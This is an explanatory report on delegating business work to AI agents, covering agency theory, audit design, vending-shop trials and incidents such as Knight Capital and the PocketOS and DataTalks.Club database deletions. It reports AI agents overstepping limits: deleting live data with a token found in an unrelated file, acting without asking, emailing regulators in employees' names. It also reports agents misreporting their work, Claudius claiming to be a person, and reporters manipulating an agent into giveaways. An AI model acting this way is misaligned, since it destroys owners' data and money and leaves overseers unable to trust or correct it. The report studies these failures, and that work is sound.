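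Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare selling the firm to the agent with giving an AI system the true human utility function. The comparison is accurate, but it also shows why the remedy doesn't work for AI. A human buyer already wants money, so the sale only has to redirect that motive. With an AI system, somebody would have to specify everything the firm's owner cares about, which is the original problem.

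The source of the conflict is different as well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda against their users, though they can still behave in ways nobody wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that conflict can arise even if an agent has no selfish motives. Once training has given it a goal that differs from the principal's, each side may act in ways that leave the other worse off, as if they were bargaining. They call such a system "weakly strategic" and one that might manipulate people or resist changes to its goal "strongly strategic".

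A developer who scores an AI system only on growth will get a system that neglects upkeep. A principal can instead ask for both in words and set no numerical target for either, which is roughly equivalent to flat pay. This relies on the agent to follow instructions without a reward for each one, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom rely on the manager's willingness to work. In an AI system that willingness comes from earlier training, so the principal has to test for it.

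A principal can test an AI agent more thoroughly than a job applicant, for example by running it on the same task 30 times before deploying it, and can log every command the agent gives. But the log doesn't record the reasons for those commands. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes a similar point, and adds that an agent that continues to learn may change after the principal has handed over authority. Employees can also change after they are hired, but an update to an AI system can change every copy overnight.

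### Terms that still work

The remedies that still work are those that don't depend on what the agent wants. Narrowing the agent's authority is the most reliable, provided the limits are enforced through the payment system or passwords and not just stated in the instructions. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an office can more easily ban personal calls than limit them to 2% of working hours. Similarly, withholding a payment tool is easier than judging whether each payment was reasonable.

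Limits also determine what the agent may do in cases its instructions don't cover. If it may do anything that isn't forbidden, every omitted prohibition gives it more authority, whereas if it may do only what the principal has listed, an omission prevents some useful work. The second default is safer when mistakes would do serious harm, but it works badly unless the agent has a way to get permission for unlisted actions.

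The terms of the delegation can include a duty to ask. If a question takes $20 of the principal's time and an unwanted purchase wastes $500, the agent should ask whenever the chance that the purchase is unwanted exceeds 4%. But the agent has to estimate that chance, and in Mehta's experiments, agents' stated confidence was barely better than guessing at identifying their failures. Rules that anyone can check are more dependable, such as requiring the agent to ask before any purchase over $300 or any payment to a new supplier.

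When judging whether an agent is loyal, what it asks about matters more than how often it asks. Frequent questions can suggest loyalty, since an agent with the right goal loses little when a person overrules it. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who consider this signal, warn that a strategic agent could exploit it by asking only about harmless matters.

In 2026, OpenAI dropped a planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The model sometimes continued with a task without asking the user, or turned to external tools when that was unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up when work got hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while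 letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

That difficulty is understandable, because a missing permission is another obstacle to finishing the task. The evidence is OpenAI's own description of its tests, though a company has little reason to invent a fault that prevents a launch.

The model also sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. An audit should therefore use records that the agent can't alter, rather than the agent's own summary. Reading every record is rarely practical, since 10,000 decisions at two minutes each would take about 333 hours. A random sample of 300 takes ten hours and has a 95% chance of including at least one error if 1% of decisions are wrong. Sampling therefore works well for common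 errors that do limited damage. Rare actions that could be ruinous need approval in advance, because a sample would probably miss a single disastrous decision and an audit would come too late to prevent it.

The principal should also be free to revise the terms. Unlike most software, an employee can demand more money before agreeing to a change. Reviewing a proxy at regular intervals helps only under the conditions described earlier, including that the agent doesn't interfere. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent might accept correction more readily if its designers leave it uncertain about its goal, because a person's instructions then give it information it needs about that goal.

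### Agents that delegate to other agents

Jensen and Meckling noticed that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation, since managers work through people they can't fully control. AI agents are now in the same position when they pass parts of a task to other agents. For example, Anthropic put an AI manager in charge of the AI shopkeeper in its Project Vend trial.

Each transfer can lose part of the instruction. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) studies this in an experiment where one AI agent receives a task and can refuse it, do it alone, forward it unchanged, or forward an altered version, perhaps with sensitive context missing. The subordinate sees only what the first agent sends, not the original task or the first agent's reasoning. Suppose an owner asks for new quotes from suppliers but wants nobody to contact a firm she is suing. If the first agent passes on only "email every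 supplier in the file", a subordinate that follows the instruction exactly will email that firm too.

A subordinate agent may not see the harmful part of a task in the piece it receives, so it has less reason to refuse or ask questions. If each transfer preserves a given condition of the original request 90% of the time, that condition survives three transfers only about 73% of the time. Sending the original request along with each piece would help, but it would also spread confidential details to more agents.

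*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* proposes that no sub-agent receive more authority than the agent delegating to it was granted. This rule is necessary, but it doesn't limit the sub-agents' combined authority. An agent allowed to spend $10,000 could give five sub-agents a limit of $10,000 each. This would follow the rule, yet together the sub-agents could spend $50,000. The agents therefore have to share a single limit on anything they use up, such as money or computing time.

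A long chain also makes it hard to find out who made a mistake. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between AI agents, describes an agent that delegates the sourcing of goods to a broker agent, which delegates the booking to a carrier agent. If the carrier agent breaks a rule, any of the three might be at fault. Under the proposal, both sides sign a new record of obligations each time a task is passed on, and each agent's permanent record includes how well it chose and instructed the agents below it. The signed records would at least show where a condition was dropped, though legal responsibility is a separate matter.

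The person at the top is still responsible. *Intelligent AI Delegation* stresses the need to establish how many agents one human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. A principal who adds agents faster than reviewers may keep the right to overrule the agents but lose the ability to do so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economists who separate *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the ability to get one's choice carried out.

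### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In February 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers, had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia wrote an AI tool to sort them. He was a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. He had no experience of government or health care, and he finished the first version on his second day. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and found that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning fit to cancel.

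The instructions told the model to flag anything that didn't directly support patient care. ProPublica had experts examine the prompts and found that terms such as "core medical/benefits" and "necessary consultant" were left undefined. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the opening lines, which told the model to spare IT infrastructure that directly supports patient care. The model still flagged internet service for VA offices, on the grounds that it was several layers removed from patients.

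A person who knew hospitals would have filled that gap without thinking. She would also have known that the VA had a hiring freeze, which made bringing work in-house unrealistic. The tool flagged more than 500 contracts as work that VA staff could easily do.

Other errors were largely failures of execution rather than of vague wording. The model read only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. It valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The valuation errors were avoidable because public databases already held the correct values. A quick look at the results would also have raised suspicion, since 1,100 contracts at that price come to more than $37 billion. Lavingia told ProPublica that VA staff later corrected the values.

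In one case the model found no information about a contract and flagged it anyway, on the assumption that it was for administrative support. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. An instruction to return such cases to a person would have taken almost no effort to add. ProPublica's reporters also found that every clarification added to the prompt because of past errors addressed the flagging of too few contracts. Nobody seems to have made similar corrections for flagging too many.

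Formal authority stayed with people. Lavingia said he only delivered a list and nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. It is less clear how much real authority the reviewers had. Employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and one email limited their response to 255 characters. Those conditions may have changed by the time his list reached staff.

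ProPublica found that the VA cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. This doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations, because officials might have chosen some of the same contracts without it. ProPublica reported that the VA put the total number of cancelled contracts at nearly 600, while Democratic members of the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 and found significant errors in the department's lists. To separate the tool's influence from the officials' judgement, an auditor would need to know who approved each cancellation, what they had read and how long they had to object.

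## Trying the agent with small sums first

A trial on a few hundred contracts whose value the VA's staff already knew would probably have exposed the $34 million error before anyone acted on the list. A principal who gives an agent money can likewise start with a sum they can afford to lose. Andon Labs has run several trials like this, first with a simulated vending machine and then with real shops.

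### Designing the trial

Suppose the owner of a chain of shops wants an AI agent to do the buying and is willing to lose $5,000 to find out whether it can. She should put the money in a separate account with no overdraft, so the agent can't exceed the budget. She should also decide beforehand what result would persuade her to continue, because afterwards it's easy to find something encouraging in almost any result.

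The trial has to last long enough for slow problems to appear. Stock bought in the first week may not expire until the third month, and an agent that keeps careful records at first may later stop.

The trial also needs several runs, because an occasional failure can easily fail to appear in just a few. After five clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. The owner should look at the worst run as well as the average. An agent that earns $10,000 once and nothing four times has the same average as one that earns $2,000 every time, but an owner with only one shop gets only one run and would probably earn nothing with the first agent.

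She needs a baseline for the agent's result, and a simple rule such as "reorder whatever sold last week" is enough. If the rule would have earned more, the agent's profit is not a reason to hire it.

Finally, she has to decide how to count unsold stock. If she values it at what the agent paid, 500 unwanted candles don't show up as a loss. If she counts only cash, an agent that has just stocked up for Christmas appears to have lost money. One solution is to end the trial with a few weeks in which the agent buys nothing and sells what it has.

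### The first vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested AI models from early 2025 on a simulated vending machine. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores are out of date, but the way the runs failed is still instructive.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for suppliers, orders by email and gives instructions to a second agent, which stocks the vending machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. Another AI model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs, and one person did the task once, for five hours.

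| | Average score | Worst score | Fewest units sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest average, but it finished with more than it started with in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average was above $500 because of one good run, and its other four runs failed within days without a sale. Only one of the two best models' ten runs ended with more than $500 in cash. In its most successful run, Claude kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from its own storage.

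The human participant's worst score looks reassuring only because there was a single run, as Backlund and Petersson note. The participant, however, thought bankruptcy was very unlikely no matter how many times they tried.

In Claude's shortest run, the agent assumed on the morning an order was due that it had already been delivered, though the goods could still arrive later that day, so its instructions to stock the machine produced errors. It also misread the rules and concluded that ten days without sales would end the run. It wrote to executives who didn't exist, announced that the business had closed, and then noticed that the account was still being charged the $2 fee. It reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime and replied to every further prompt that there was no business left to run. The agent could have solved the original problem by waiting a few hours and checking the storage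 again.

The agent had lost only $24 by then. The account still held $476, and there was little else the agent could damage while running a vending machine. The same false belief would have cost far more in a business with staff and a lease, so the money lost in a trial can be a poor measure of how serious an error is.

Claude's sales stopped after 102 days on average, so a one-month trial would often have missed the decline. Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain the decline. Claude's working memory was full by about day 51, and across the models, the day memory filled up was barely correlated with the day sales stopped (0.17).

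### Newer simulations and a simple rule

Andon Labs later made the task harder. In *Vending-Bench 2*, as Epoch AI describes it, the agent runs the machine for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the cash left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, and Epoch AI reports that even the top models reach only a small fraction of that. An estimate is a weaker basis for comparison than a person's actual score, but the gap is very large.

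Neither version compares the agents with a simple rule. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds one to a simulation based on the sales records of a real vending company. The agent manages 20 machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Deliveries take about three days, stock expires, and each visit to refill a machine costs 35 yuan. The rule sets stock levels from the last 30 days of sales, refills each machine weekly, and adjusts prices by trying small changes. It uses only information available to the agents.

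| | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 |
| Simple rule | 211 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 |

Four of the five models did worse than the rule, and none of their 12 runs beat it. Without the rule for comparison, the results would look excellent, because all 15 runs made money and even the weakest model more than doubled its starting cash on average.

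GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule in all three of its runs. Three wins alone would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%, but the average margin was nearly three standard deviations, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The lead is less certain to hold in a different market, because all the models' runs used the same simulated world, and Shi and colleagues could not check its price responses against real data. They also wrote both the rule and the market it operates in, which may have helped the rule.

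Many of the errors were simple. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product with no recorded sales for a month, when 2,158 units were already in the warehouse. DeepSeek's agent paid for a visit to add four items to a machine that had earned 5 yuan since the day before. GLM's agent tried to place more units than the warehouse held, corrected the mistake, and repeated it five days later.

Growth was also slower late in the trial than early in 13 of the 15 runs. Holidays and weather may explain part of the slowdown, so it doesn't prove that the agents had stopped learning. An owner who projected the first month's growth over the whole period would still have overestimated the total growth.

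### Anthropic's office shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved from simulation to a real shop, which consisted of a small refrigerator and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy, while people did the physical work. Its instructions said it could sell more than the usual office snacks.

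Anthropic reported that Claudius lost money, most steeply when it bought a lot of metal cubes, which employees had started ordering as a joke, and sold them for less than they had cost. It had quoted prices without checking its costs. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount although they made up nearly all its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days.

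For about a day, the model also claimed to be a person and offered to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree to customers' requests.

A second phase went much better. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, rewrote the instructions, and added better tools, required procedures, an AI manager and a separate agent for custom merchandise. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), by the end the business rarely had a week with a negative profit margin, and it operated in San Francisco, New York and London.

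These changes overlapped, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The evidence is strongest for the tools and procedures, because they address the earlier mistakes directly. The inventory system showed what each item had cost, which made it harder to sell below cost by accident. New instructions required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request, and it then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times. Anthropic counts the procedures among its most effective changes.

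The benefit of the AI manager, called Seymour Cash, is more doubtful. After Anthropic added it, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, and it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Whether the shop gained depends on the amounts, which Anthropic doesn't report. If 100 discounts of $5 became 20, the shop would save $400, but if 20 refunds of $20 became 60, it would lose $800. Anthropic concluded that the manager hadn't helped much and might have done harm. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

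The effect of the newer models is the hardest to isolate because the tools and instructions changed at the same time. Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would have reduced discounts whatever the agent did. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to profit from metal cubes. With shops in three cities, Anthropic could have introduced each change in one city first and used the others for comparison.

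The agent improved mainly at dealing with honest customers. When Anthropic let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the setups from both phases, the reporters quickly manipulated the agent into giving products away and buying a PlayStation and a live fish, according to Retail Customer Experience.

### Andon Market's first five months

Andon Market was a much larger trial. Its agent, Luna, was told only to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, as SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports, and the founders didn't expect the shop to make much money. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month. Luna ran on Claude and had a corporate credit card, whereas Claudius had to buy everything through a person.

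Besides the candles, Luna chose board games, tote bags and books about AI. It hired two employees but didn't tell them at the start of their interviews that an AI agent would be their only boss. It scheduled nobody for opening day, found someone at the last minute, and then assigned too few people to the busy weekend hours. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and somebody had to remind it.

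In April, less than two weeks after the shop opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU this was unlikely. Later that month, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg, reported a loss of about $13,000 and Luna's estimate that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. Pesante's *Usa, il primo negozio totalmente gestito dall'Ia è in perdita* dates the same $13,000 loss to a month and a half after the opening, probably because the earlier figure was still in circulation. It also puts the investment at about $50,000, half the figure in the other reports.

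The latest figure, from September, comes from an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Screens in the shop showed that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. The reporter added that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

Even the $40,000 figure is hard to interpret. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, so if the budget covered rent, everything else, including stock, furniture and computing, cost only $2,500 more than the shop took in. That seems unlikely if sales didn't even cover the computing. Andon Labs employs and pays the staff, so some costs probably appear elsewhere in its accounts, and the full loss may well be larger than $40,000. But part of the money was spent on furniture and unsold goods, which are still worth something.

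The break-even estimate has a similar gap. Sales of $500 a day are about $15,000 a month. If goods cost half their selling price, that leaves $7,500, which covers the rent but no wages.

Reports of success need the same care. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* says that Andon Labs' café in Stockholm took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in two weeks, but that figure is revenue, not profit. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explicitly labels the $14,000 from its seven vending machines as sales rather than profit.

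It's also unclear how much of the shop's performance is due to the agent. Luna described itself to Sherwood News as the de facto chief executive, with a board of advisers at Andon Labs. But one of the clerks told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, that he was almost running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. The staff also ignore some of Luna's requests, such as its repeated demand that they pick up an electrical cover in the floor, which it mistakes for a stray coaster. A company that copied the arrangement with less experienced staff might get worse results from the same model.

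### From a small stock to a large one

A failed trial is usually more informative than a successful one. An agent that mistakes an expected delivery for a completed one will probably do so with $5 million as well as with $500, because the mistake doesn't depend on the amount. A successful trial shows only that the agent handled the problems that arise with small sums.

Backlund and Petersson tested the effect of the starting balance directly, though on a small scale, by giving GPT-4o mini $100, $500 or $2,500. It sold far fewer items with $100 because the daily fee used up the money before it could establish the business. With $2,500 it sold slightly more than with $500, but the runs varied too much to support a firm conclusion. A single vending machine also can't make use of much extra money.

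Larger sums attract people who want to take them. If working out how to trick an agent takes $1,000 worth of someone's time, hardly anyone will do it to get free crisps, except for fun. It becomes a good investment once the agent can approve an order for $50,000. Anthropic's employees did try to buy gold bars below the market price, but they were colleagues testing a shop and had no reason to hide a trick that worked. A fund that manages millions will attract professionals, although the trial may have exaggerated the danger to an office shop because the employees were more mischievous than ordinary customers.

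More money also makes new strategies worthwhile. An employee proposed that Claudius agree now on a fixed price for onions to be bought in January, and Seymour Cash drafted a contract for 400 pounds at $260. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. An office shop gains little from fixing prices in advance, but large food buyers do it routinely, and different types of contract are subject to different laws. A new setting, like a larger budget, can present an agent with situations that a small trial didn't include. The agent in the Stockholm café had to deal with city regulators, which it wouldn't have to do when running a vending machine, and it sent them emails in the names of two employees.

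A large buyer or seller also moves prices, as Waddell & Reed did. Suppose a trading strategy earns 1% before the agent's own orders affect the market, and every $1 million it trades lowers that return by 0.1 percentage points. The agent would earn 0.9% trading $1 million but lose 1% trading $20 million.

| Sum traded | Lost by moving the price | Net return | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.001% | 0.999% | about $100 |
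| $1 million | 0.1% | 0.9% | $9,000 |
| $5 million | 0.5% | 0.5% | $25,000 |
| $10 million | 1% | 0% | $0 |
| $20 million | 2% | −1% | −$200,000 |

The $10,000 trial measures the strategy's return almost perfectly but does not reveal the loss at $20 million. Repeating the trial a hundred times would not help, because the cost that causes the loss is too small to notice at $10,000.

A principal can avoid part of this problem by copying the trial instead of enlarging it. A thousand vending machines with $500 each are much closer to the tested conditions than one account with $500,000, and a customer who tricks one machine gets only what is in it. This works only if the copies have separate accounts. Even then, a trick that works on one copy will probably work on all of them.

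The best argument that small trials are too pessimistic is that models improve. In early 2025, even the best model had a run in which it sold nothing. In October 2026, all 15 AutoVend runs made a profit on a more complicated task, though the two simulations are too different for an exact comparison. Andon Labs plans to give Luna each new model as it comes out, and its founders told KTVU that one of these models could well make the shop profitable during the lease.

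But a new model also makes the old trial less relevant. Some weaknesses carry over, as Claudius' eagerness to please did from Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5, and nobody could have predicted which would. An owner who replaces a tested agent with a better one may be right to expect fewer mistakes, but she has no record of how the new one behaves with her money.

She can deal with both problems by raising the budget in steps and repeating the cheapest tests whenever the model changes. At each step she should check whether the agent is paying more than the market price, whether strangers have started to contact it, and whether it has done anything new. If she doubles the budget every month, it will take ten months to go from $5,000 to about $5 million, and her supplier may well have replaced the model by then.

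## Running the agent and limiting errors of execution

An agent with a sound objective can still lose $5 million in an afternoon, even if its owner has tested it thoroughly and rewritten that objective several times. It may believe something false, pay the wrong amount, act on the wrong target or repeat a step endlessly. The losses from such mistakes are usually small unless the agent acts faster than people can notice and react, or does something that nobody can undo.

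### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital Americas was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million on trades nobody had ordered. The most detailed account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It was supposed to stop once it had traded the number of shares the customer had asked for. An old function in the program, Power Peg, had used a counter to determine when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

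In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a scheme the New York Stock Exchange was launching for small investors' orders. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. It installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion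 of shares it didn't own.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and its updates were delayed when trading was heavy.

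The staff then made things worse by leaving SMARS connected to the market while they looked for the fault, and by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers still held Power Peg, so new orders activated it there too.

The selling program in the 2010 flash crash had followed its instructions exactly, whereas Knight's loss was an execution failure.

### What stopping after five minutes would have saved

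A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

The losses weren't even, though, and the SEC's order has no minute-by-minute figures. Partway through, Knight removed the good code, which increased the number of faulty servers, so the early minutes may well have cost less than average. If the rate of loss had climbed steadily from zero, the first five minutes would have cost only about $5.7 million. The final loss also depended on the prices Knight got when it closed its positions, and a smaller position is easier to sell without moving the price.

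An automatic stop could have acted much sooner. Knight built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, or about $148 million per minute of trading. At that pace, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which would be $140,000 on a $2 million position. The loss after a stop would have been somewhat higher, because orders already on their way to the exchanges can still go through.

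The calculation works for any agent that loses money at a steady rate:

loss = rate of loss × (time to notice + time to stop).

The loss an agent causes can't exceed the resources it can reach. At Knight, people noticed the position early but took most of an hour to stop the program, so more alarms alone might not have helped much. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

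A broker that disconnects from the market needlessly also loses business. Suppose a needless five-minute stop would have cost Knight $100,000. Five more minutes of a real fault cost $51 million on average, so stopping was worth it if the chance of a real fault was above about 0.2%. A firm can calculate this threshold in advance and write it into its procedures, which is much easier than working it out while losses mount.

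Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million the year before, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, the first under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to have controls against such orders.

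### Lobstar Wilde's gift

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to give a stranger roughly $300 but gave away its entire holding of a cryptocurrency. Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, had given the agent a wallet with $50,000, an account on X and permission to do whatever it liked. Strangers had created a cryptocurrency named LOBSTAR in its honour and given it about 5% of the tokens. A user on X asked for 4 SOL, another cryptocurrency, to treat an uncle's tetanus. That was worth a little over $300, but the agent sent him 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens.

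Reports of the tokens' value differ because the price kept changing. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA envoie (in)volontairement plus de 440 000 dollars en cryptomonnaies* puts it at $250,000 at the time of the transfer and more than $440,000 after the price rose. The recipient sold all the tokens within about 15 minutes for some $40,000, according to ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*, though Cryptoast says he sold only some of them. The larger figures are the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price. But there were few buyers, so each sale pushed the price down, and Pash couldn't have quickly sold the tokens for $250,000 either.

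Why the agent sent so many tokens is uncertain, but one theory is a misplaced decimal point. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives the intended number as 52,439, a thousandth of what the agent sent. ITC.ua reports a similar idea from a user, who suggested that the agent had misread another program's reply.

Pash (writing as pashpashpash) gives a different cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session had crashed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit, and he had to start a new one. The agent read its old conversations and relearned its habit of giving tokens to people who begged for money, but not that it already owned millions of them. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens and assumed they all came from the new purchase.

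Pash's account explains why the agent sent its entire balance. A misplaced decimal point would have produced that amount only by coincidence. The figure of 52,439 may just be the number sent divided by a thousand. Pash could also examine the agent's records, which outsiders could not. But the press reports don't independently confirm his account, and he was explaining a failure of his own system.

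On either theory, the agent could give away more than the $50,000 that Pash put in the wallet. Gifts from strangers had increased its holdings, and it could send everything in one transfer.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The best-documented case of a coding agent deleting a company's live data happened at PocketOS in April 2026, because both PocketOS and its hosting company published accounts. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing.

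The agent ran into a problem with a login credential and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from a company called Railway. It searched for a token (a digital key) that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also worked for deletions. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and a single command erased it in nine seconds, along with the backups stored on the same volume.

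When Crane asked why, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. It listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands the user hadn't requested. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause, since it was written afterwards in answer to an accusing question. The command itself is much better established, because both companies quote it.

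Crane writes that every Railway token gives full access. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token and says that Crane's was the broadest, though he concedes that the setup didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, only a written rule barred the agent from the live data.

The deletion happened on a Friday. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, because the newest backup he could find was three months old. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data, so the lasting damage was much smaller than Crane feared when he wrote his account.

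### A deletion that the owner watched

Two months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. The engineer Alexey Grigorev describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that keeps a file listing everything it has built. He had moved to a new laptop without that file, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began building them again.

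Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He also copied the old file across so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, and he didn't notice. It then proposed letting Terraform destroy what it had built, which sounded sensible to him, so he didn't intervene. But the file now listed the real systems, and the command deleted them along with two and a half years of students' work.

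The automatic backups disappeared too. Amazon, which hosted the system, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. He blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent. The agent had advised him to keep his new project separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

### What each limit would have prevented

| Limit | Knight | Lobstar Wilde | PocketOS | Cost in speed |
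|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per action | Little | Nearly all of the loss | Nothing | None for ordinary actions |
| Cap per day, or on the total position | Nearly all of the loss | Nearly all of the loss | Nothing | Halts the agent on busy days |
| Delay before the action takes effect | Little | All, if someone checked in time | All | The full delay, every time |
| Approval by a person | Impractical | Probably all | Probably all | However long the person takes |
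| Separate backup | Nothing | Nothing | Most of the loss | Almost none until it is needed |

**Caps.** A cap on the size of each action limits the total loss only if something also limits the number of actions. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on trade size would have let nearly all of them through. An agent that may spend $500 at a time and pays once a second can spend $1.8 million in an hour.

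A daily cap solves that problem, but the total loss it allows depends on how often someone checks the accounts. With a cap of $2,000 a day, an error that goes unnoticed for 30 days can cost $60,000. An owner who can afford to lose $6,000 and checks once a month should therefore set the cap at $200 a day. If she checks every day, she can set it at $6,000 a day for the same risk.

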